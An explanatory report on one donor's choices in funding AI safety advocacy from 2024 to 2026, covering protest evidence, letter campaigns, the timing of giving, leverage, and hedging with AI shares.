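In 2024 Dickens planned to give $40,000. He agreed with the standard advice that a small donor should give everything to the best option, but split the money anyway. He ranked the AI Safety and Governance Fund first because it planned to buy advertisements to test which arguments about AI risk convince people, which was cheap and could improve everyone's later campaigns. He planned to give it only $5,000 because its budget was small.

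Dickens planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, which he ranked second. It organizes protests and lobbies Congress. He had already given $5,000 to PauseAI Global, which supports volunteers who run protests, at a time when he thought the two were a single organization. He was 60% confident that advocacy aimed at policymakers would do more good than public advocacy if both had equal funding, but he thought the next dollar would do more good if it went to protests, because so few people fund them.

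Later records differ slightly from the plan. In 2025 Dickens wrote that he had given the AI Safety and Governance Fund $10,000. His profile on Manifund, a site where charities post fundraising pitches, lists $5,050 for the fund's project, $5,000 for PauseAI US and $5,451 for stipends for PauseAI volunteers. The profile covers only gifts made through the site, so he may have given the rest directly.

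| Group | Main activity | Rank in 2024 | Dickens's view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Governance Fund | Tests messages about AI risk | 1 | Optimistic, but unsure the work would scale; no further gift |
| PauseAI US | Protests, letter campaigns, lobbying | 2 | Favorite; $40,000 planned |
| Center for AI Policy | Drafts and promotes AI safety law | 3 | Not discussed |
| Palisade Research | Shows policymakers what AI can do in an attack | 4 | Still one of his favorites |
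| MIRI | Campaigns to halt frontier AI development | 5 | Better than a year earlier |

Between the two rounds, in September 2025, Dickens published his report for Rethink Priorities, which covered the state of AI safety work and its gaps. He went through a list of possible projects, quickly weighed the pros and cons of each, and chose four:

- talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI;
- write legislation to reduce that risk;
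- campaign for AI companies to train language models to be friendlier to animals;
- develop or evaluate plans for animal welfare after AI has transformed the world.

Protests aren't on the list. Dickens said that he prefers political advocacy in the abstract, but that most of the information about whether it works comes from the people who do it, and he can't trust them to judge themselves honestly. Political advocacy is also less neglected than protests. So he chose protests partly because he could check the evidence himself.

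Dickens planned to give all $40,000 of his 2025 donation to PauseAI US. He thought someone should be organizing protests, and the only other group doing so in the US was Stop AI, whose methods he doubted. He also thought someone should run letter campaigns on particular bills, and only PauseAI US did. PauseAI US was also small and had no support from grantmakers.

Dickens's opinion of MIRI had also risen. Its 2025 book had done better than he expected, at about the 75th percentile of his predictions, and he trusted his favorable view of MIRI more because he had held it for ten years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grantmaker he trusted most, was matching gifts to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade up to $900,000. If the match was one for one and the fund would not otherwise have put the money to good use, a dollar for PauseAI US had to do as much good as two dollars for MIRI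 to be an equally good donation. Dickens mentioned the matches but didn't make this comparison.

Dickens would have to fund political groups separately, because most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which can give to 501(c)(3) charities but not to political groups. Donations to 501(c)(3) charities are tax-deductible. Many political groups are 501(c)(4) organizations, which can lobby more freely. His tentative favorite among the political groups was ControlAI, the only one that campaigned for a pause. He hadn't decided whether to fund it, or congressional candidates such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Both had sponsored state AI laws that he thought were far too weak to prevent extinction.

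Dickens published *Where I Am Donating in 2026* on Philosophical Multicore on November 16, 2026. He begins by saying that he spent 200 hours on the decision the year before and didn't want to do that again.

### What rain can show about protests

Dickens says he had only vague arguments for protests when he first gave to PauseAI. He had suspected that people protest mainly because it is fun and makes them feel useful. He also distrusted sociology, which he thought had about the worst replication record of any field. He was most impressed by a group of studies that use rain as a natural experiment.

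Protests are hard to study because a town with a big protest probably had many sympathizers to begin with, and might have voted the way the protesters wanted anyway. Rain keeps people at home whether or not their town is sympathetic, so researchers can compare towns where it rained on the day of a nationwide protest with similar towns that stayed dry. Dickens reported that studies of several movements had found the protesters' positions slightly more popular where it didn't rain.

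Even a slight increase in support can be large per protester. Suppose 0.4% of residents protest in dry towns and 0.2% in wet ones, and support for the cause ends up at 50% in the dry towns and 49.5% in the wet ones. The difference is 0.2 percentage points in protesters and 0.5 in supporters, or 2.5 extra supporters for each extra protester.

The rainfall method has weaknesses that more studies of the same kind don't remove. It assumes that rain affects opinion only through its effect on the protest. Neighboring towns also share their weather, so a thousand towns may amount to only a few dozen independent comparisons.

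In April 2025 Dickens reviewed what he considered the five strongest studies of protest outcomes. The evidence was better than he had expected, and it left him "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations help. In November he reviewed research on disruptive and violent protests, and found the evidence on disruption mixed. This supported his decision not to fund Stop AI, which had blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Dickens thinks the group is morally justified in blockading AI companies, but he doubts that blockades work.

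### From national marches to small AI protests

The studies that persuaded Dickens looked at nationwide protests, but the AI protests he funds are small. In *Do Small Protests Work?*, which he sent out through Philosophical Multicore in November 2025, he called the available evidence on small protests weak but thought they may help.

The rain studies offer some support here because they measure what local turnout adds. People in a rained-out town still saw the national protest on the news, so the difference between wet and dry towns comes from the local crowd. But that crowd belonged to a well-known movement. Twenty people outside an AI company's office, with no national march behind them, may have much less effect. The studies also leave out movements that never grew large enough to organize a nationwide protest.

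This last gap is especially awkward for Dickens because he thinks most of the expected value of AI protests comes from a small chance that they grow a lot, perhaps after an AI accident frightens the public. The rain studies show roughly what protests achieve once a movement is big, but he has to guess the odds that AI protests will grow that big. In 2025 he noted that the protests had had no big visible effects in the past year, and counted this as weak evidence against them.

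The movement shows some signs of growth. Joseph Miller, an organizer at PauseAI UK, predicted that its March Against AI Extinction would be the largest AI safety demonstration in the world "by a substantial margin". Miller has also organized a protest with Pull the Plug, a group with broader concerns, and observed that AI safety people tend to favor such coalitions in theory but have misgivings in practice. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and demands. A movement that grows through coalitions may reach more people, but with a vaguer message. Dickens accepts that a popular movement can drift from its aims, but thinks private lobbying has already done so.

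Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates founded a grassroots group and so isn't neutral, but the claim is consistent with Dickens's finding two years earlier that protests were neglected, when MIRI had more than 100 times as much money as PauseAI.

### The claim that PauseAI US does harm

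The sharpest criticism of Dickens's choice came from Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, the group Dickens had just ranked first. Samin commented on the 2024 post that PauseAI was likely to do more harm than good, and that PauseAI US was worse than PauseAI Global. He advised Dickens to give to PauseAI Global instead, and everyone else to give to neither.

Samin's main example was a February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". He said OpenAI was only working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, and discussing suicide prevention among veterans. Most of the protesters came because they were worried about extinction risk, and those he spoke to felt deceived when they learned the details. He feared that such tactics would eventually backfire badly.

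Samin was competing with PauseAI US for the same donors, which is a reason for caution. But he doesn't seem to have been writing just to win the money, since he recommended MIRI as the default choice for donors and corrected Dickens's account of his own fund in a way he said should lower its standing.

Dickens had already read Samin's exchange with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US about the protest. He agreed that the message was misleading and said that deliberate deception would be close to a dealbreaker, but he didn't think this was deliberate. He considered one mistake weak evidence of more to come, so he kept his ranking. Greg Colbourn, who had given significant amounts to both PauseAI groups, argued that there is too little time left to hold campaigners to a perfect standard. Samin replied that he wanted honest action and was not arguing for inaction.

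One misleading slogan doesn't show that PauseAI US does net harm, and Samin didn't estimate the damage. But Dickens had rated other groups lower for hiding their real concerns about AI behind more respectable ones. A protest about the Pentagon, attended mostly by people worried about extinction, partly shares that fault.

### Letters to Congress

By 2025 Dickens thought letter campaigns might be the most important thing PauseAI US does. MIRI and ControlAI had web pages that helped people contact their representatives, but neither had run a campaign on a particular bill. In May 2025 PauseAI US organized letters against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Given that margin, probably no single campaign decided the vote, though letters may have helped turn senators against the moratorium earlier.

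That November Dickens published a cost-effectiveness analysis and concluded that writing to representatives is worthwhile and neglected. Any such estimate multiplies the chance that the letters change a law by the good the law would do, and compares the result with the cost. To illustrate with figures that are not Dickens's, suppose a $40,000 campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether a bill passes, and the bill would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The campaign would then save an expected 800 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $50 each. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, it would save an expected 8 people, at $5,000 each.

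Nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten. An estimate like this can show that letters are worth trying, but it can't reliably rank them against lobbying or protests. The second probability is particularly uncertain for Dickens, because the laws Congress might pass are milder than a ban, and he supports them largely as steps towards one.

### Readers' donations

Dickens spent 200 hours on his 2025 decision about where to give $40,000, which works out to $200 an hour. The time was better spent if we also count his readers' donations. Jens Aslaug commented on the 2025 post that Dickens's posts, especially the one from 2024, had inspired a large part of almost $30,000 in donations over the past year. About 70% of the total, or roughly $21,000, went to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade. Aslaug wasn't sure where the money would have gone otherwise, so Dickens can't take credit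 for all of it.

Other readers used the reviews without adopting the ranking. Zach Stein-Perlman said the ranking was negatively correlated with his own beliefs about the groups, which he had largely taken from people he trusted. But he thought some of the problems Dickens had found were probably real, and said he would now either form more of his own views or raise those problems with the people he deferred to.

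## When to give, and how to invest money meant for charity

Most of Dickens's charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, which keeps it invested until he picks a recipient, so he has to decide how fast to spend it as well as who should get it. He began his October 2026 post *How I'm thinking about giving now vs. later for AI safety* by saying that he had been trying for eight years to come up with a good model.

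The main reason to wait is that invested money grows. At a return of 5% a year, $40,000 becomes about $65,000 in ten years. A donor may also learn something while waiting. If Dickens had given away all his money in 2016, it would probably have gone to causes he now ranks lower. But good opportunities may disappear, richer donors may fund them first, or a catastrophe may come before the donor has spent anything.

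In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) worked through several simple models of this choice, and they didn't strongly favor either option. Giving later looks better in the simplest model, where the movement doesn't grow and nobody outside it spends anything on the problem. Giving now looks better if the movement is growing fast or outsiders are increasing their spending, because a dollar is a larger share of the available money today than it will be later. If donors can only lower the risk temporarily, they should spend a fraction of their budget in each period.

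Some people had argued that philanthropists should give later because they are more patient than most others who spend money. Dickens replied that this argument doesn't necessarily apply to existential risk. He also found that the probability of extinction has relatively little effect on when to give, possibly because a high risk has two opposing effects. It makes it more likely that saved money will never help anyone, but it also makes preventing this decade's catastrophe less valuable, because another may follow. A high P(doom) is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than it seems, and the timing of the danger matters more.

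### AI timelines and the speed of spending

Dickens had wanted a model in which the world faces some risk every year and donors choose how much to spend in each period. He worked on it for about 200 hours but couldn't solve it, so he reduced the choice to two dates, now and a century from now. A year later he had a new idea and wrote a working program in an hour.

The program in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) treats the danger as a single event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in every area, arrives at an unknown date. If donors have paid for enough safety research by then, things go well, and otherwise everyone dies. All AI safety donors act together, and once a decade they choose what share of their capital to spend on research. They can buy research instantly and in any quantity. The time until AGI and the cost of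 making it safe both follow lognormal distributions, so either could turn out to be many times its median.

If *K* is the capital at the start of a decade, *s* the share spent and *r* the yearly return, then:

capital at the start of the next decade = *K* × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *r*)^10

The program looks for the spending schedule with the highest expected welfare over two centuries. Welfare is zero if everyone dies. Otherwise it is the logarithm of the capital left when AGI arrives, so each doubling of that capital adds the same amount of welfare. The user supplies the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and standard deviation for both the date of AGI and the cost of research.

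| Median date of AGI | Best schedule in the model |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Little or nothing while AGI is very unlikely, rising to about 3% a year near the median date, then less |
| A hundred years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In the middle row, donors spend 30% of their money in the peak decade. If, for example, they start that decade with $100 million and earn 5% a year, they spend $30 million and the other $70 million grows to about $114 million. They end the decade with more money than they started with, even though they are spending as fast as the model ever recommends on that timeline. Shorter timelines do mean faster spending, as Dickens had suspected, but the rates stay low even with AGI a decade away.

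William Kiely objected in the comments that these rates depend on the odd assumption that money left in donors' accounts would still matter after friendly AGI. He argued that if friendly AGI would bring a future of astronomical value, that money hardly matters, and donors should make friendly AGI as likely as possible. Dickens answered that an earlier draft had worked that way. It recommended spending a much larger share of the budget each decade, and sometimes all of it at once, but shorter timelines still meant faster spending. He changed it because a model in which money has only one use will obviously recommend spending a lot on that use.

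That argument is a good defense of the direction of the result, but the 3% and 5% figures still have little support. They come from the version that values leftover money, and Dickens said he had no well-formed opinion about what the world would be like after AGI. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction should probably use the earlier draft's assumption and spend faster.

The rates also apply to donors as a group. If other donors are spending too slowly, one donor can make up part of the difference by giving everything now. In 2021 Dickens thought funders of work on the long-term future were more likely than not spending too slowly, though he expected them to speed up as more projects appeared and more of their wealth became easy to sell.

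Another commenter, Alex HT, asked about labor, which seemed scarcer than money. People can do research or recruit more researchers, and recruiting works somewhat like investing. Dickens ran his program assuming that 1% of the necessary labor was in place, that recruiting would increase it by 20% a year, and that AGI was expected around 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050. The result depends on a movement being able to grow by 20% a year for three decades, or about 200-fold, and on new recruits being useful immediately. Dickens wasn't sure he had modeled the problem correctly.

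### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The 2021 model has one decision per decade, which is too coarse for the argument donors were having by 2026. The philosopher Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, thinks large donors should keep most of their money invested until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI investments may have very high returns before then. If they wait, donors could also hire AI that fully substitutes for human workers, which MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029.

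Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30–50%, mainly because other donors already own AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, the fortunes of AI company employees and investors who have promised to give will grow too. If they then give $1 trillion a year, the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

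Manifund adds that new organizations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors need practice too. These points count against the 2021 model, which assumes that money becomes research at once. They are also more convincing than the trillion-dollar example, which assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving and that people who have pledged fortunes will give them.

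The two sides are closer than they look from the 5% and 50% figures. MacAskill would still fund the good opportunities available now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thinks the best spending will often be the kind that helps donors give more effectively later, and Manifund thinks most good giving today already does that.

Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in a reply that a reader posted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argued that by the time the money arrives, people will either be dead, have lost control, or be winning and have plenty of funding. Carol N, another commenter, traced the dispute to a difference in values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so steering towards the best ones may matter more than survival, and a donor may be able to do that better later.

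Dickens shares both concerns, but his preferred policy is to stop companies from building superintelligence. A campaign for that policy has to succeed before they build it, so money saved for the intelligence explosion would arrive too late to help.

Donors to other causes face the same choice. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, reasoned that it makes sense to give to global health now, because there will be nobody to help in 2040 if superintelligence goes badly, and nobody will need much help if it goes well. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead make most human labor worthless, leaving billions of people poor while investments soar, in which case savings would be very useful. Tristan Cook thought it more likely that money would stop being useful, because humans would be extinct or powerless, or the world would be too strange for private wealth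 to matter much. Maresca's scenario is possible, but saving for it means betting on one fairly specific future.

### How much investment risk to take

A donor has to invest whatever they don't give away. A private saver is usually cautious because a second million dollars improves their life less than the first. But when a donor supplies 1% of a cause's funding, doubling their money raises the cause's total by only 1%, so their last dollar does almost as much good as their first. This makes a risky investment with a higher expected return more attractive to the donor than to the saver.

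Dickens argued in 2020 that altruists can therefore use leverage, which means borrowing money to invest. He thought they might want to hold two to three dollars of investments for each dollar they own, and perhaps much more if practical problems didn't get in the way. The standard formula is:

leverage = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is what the investment earns above the cost of borrowing. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, and variance is its square. A risk aversion of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, as in the 2021 model, and higher numbers mean more caution. For example, if the excess return is 5% and volatility is 16%, the best leverage with a risk aversion of 1 is 0.05 / (1 × 0.0256), or about 1.95. With a risk aversion of 2, it is about 0.98, so the investor shouldn't borrow.

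The formula comes from subtracting a risk penalty from the expected gain. The penalty is half of risk aversion × leverage² × variance. In the same example, with a risk aversion of 1, an investor who doesn't borrow gets a risk-adjusted excess return of 3.7% a year. Leverage of 1.95 raises this to 4.9%, but leverage of 3 lowers it to 3.5%. The top of Dickens's range is therefore optimal only with a better investment than this one or a risk aversion of about 0.65. The formula also assumes that the investor can keep adjusting the loan as prices move. At a leverage of 1.95, a sudden fall of a little over 50% would wipe out the investor's whole stake.

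In November 2025 Dickens discussed a related point in *Upside Volatility Is Bad*. Investors often complain that standard deviation is a bad measure of risk, usually because it counts unexpectedly large gains as well as losses. A simple example, not from Dickens, shows why large gains can still be a problem. One investment always returns 10%. Another returns nothing nine times in ten and doubles the investor's money the tenth time. Both return 10% on average and neither ever loses money, but to someone with logarithmic utility the second is worth only as much as a guaranteed 7.2% return, because each extra dollar from the doubling is worth less to them as they get richer.

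### Gains that other donors share

The case for taking more risk weakens if all donors hold the same investments. Suppose a cause has so many donors that no single donor has much effect on total funding, and the value of an extra dollar halves when total funding doubles. A donor whose money alone doubles can do about twice as much good, but if everyone's money doubles, each dollar does half as much good and the donor gains nothing.

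This is why Dickens (2020), in *Asset Allocation and Leverage for Altruists with Constraints*, judged investments by what they add to the combined portfolio of all altruists. A donor can improve that portfolio by raising its expected return or by holding assets that don't move with it, but usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. To weigh the two, Dickens extended mean-variance optimization, the usual method for balancing expected return against variance.

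In the standard theory, a small donor should add an investment only if its expected excess return exceeds this hurdle:

risk aversion × correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of everyone's combined holdings

Suppose an investment and other altruists' wealth both have a volatility of 30%, and risk aversion is 1. If their correlation is 0.8, the investment has to earn more than 7.2% a year above the cost of borrowing, whereas with no correlation it only has to earn more than the cost of borrowing. AI shares are likely to be close to the 0.8 case, because so many AI safety donors made their money in technology. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks the philanthropic portfolio is overexposed to Anthropic in particular, and that other investments can provide better returns, mostly through leverage.

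### AI shares as a hedge

A separate argument for AI shares is based on mission-correlated investing, which the EA Forum post *When to diversify?* defines as investing so as to have more money when money is more valuable. If AI advances unexpectedly fast, safety work becomes more urgent and AI shares probably rise, so the donor has more to give when it is most useful. People often call this strategy mission hedging.

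Such an investment can be worthwhile even if its average return is lower. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary portfolio returns 10% either way. AI shares gain 40% if progress is fast and lose 30% if it is slow, for an average return of 5%. For each dollar invested, the ordinary portfolio does 1.65 units of good on average and the AI shares do 1.75. But if a dollar does only 1.2 times as much good when progress is fast, the ordinary portfolio does more good, 1.21 units against 1.19. It also does more good if a dollar does twice as much when progress is fast but the shares move in the expected direction only two times in three.

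Dickens argued against the idea in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, a conclusion he labeled "likely". He said the answer depends on how the value of money changes with AI progress, how volatile that progress is, and how closely any investment tracks it. He explained in the comments that his simulations used leverage to bring both the AI shares and the alternative portfolio to 30% volatility, so neither could do better just by being riskier. A reader suggested that the AI shares should perhaps have more leverage, since they are meant to pay off only if AI takes off.

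His conclusion is only about buying the shares as a hedge. A donor who thinks the stock market underestimates AI could be right to buy them even if the hedge is worthless.

The hedge could also fail when donors need it most. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the worry that AI shares will collapse in the same futures in which AGI goes badly. The usual reply is that a collapse would more likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected, in which case safety work would need less money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10% or higher, and another gave the usual reply. But a crash could also follow an accident or a government crackdown. Campaigners for regulation might then have their best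 chance just after their donors had lost their savings.

### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns AI shares also gets richer if AI companies do well, and may gradually come to favor faster AI. Critics on the EA Forum compare this to climate donors owning oil shares. Donors can never spend the money in a donor-advised fund on themselves, but the critics argue that shares held there still create a bias, because people like the idea of having a huge sum to give away. Investing in a company can also look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticize the company later.

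One reader asked whether this bias could outweigh the extra donations, given that some AI shares had more than doubled in a year, and how far donors should go to avoid the bias, since seven big technology companies made up around 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A donor with an ordinary index fund already has some of the same conflict.

Nobody in these exchanges measured the bias, but it is probably most serious for the kind of donor Dickens addresses. A global ban on superintelligence would destroy much of the value that investors now see in AI companies, so a donor who holds their shares and funds a campaign for a ban would lose money if the campaign succeeded. That donor would be tempted to hold the shares a little longer and give later. For a donor who wants a pause, the hedge is also poorly timed, because its largest gains would come after AI had advanced quickly,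 when stopping it would be harder.
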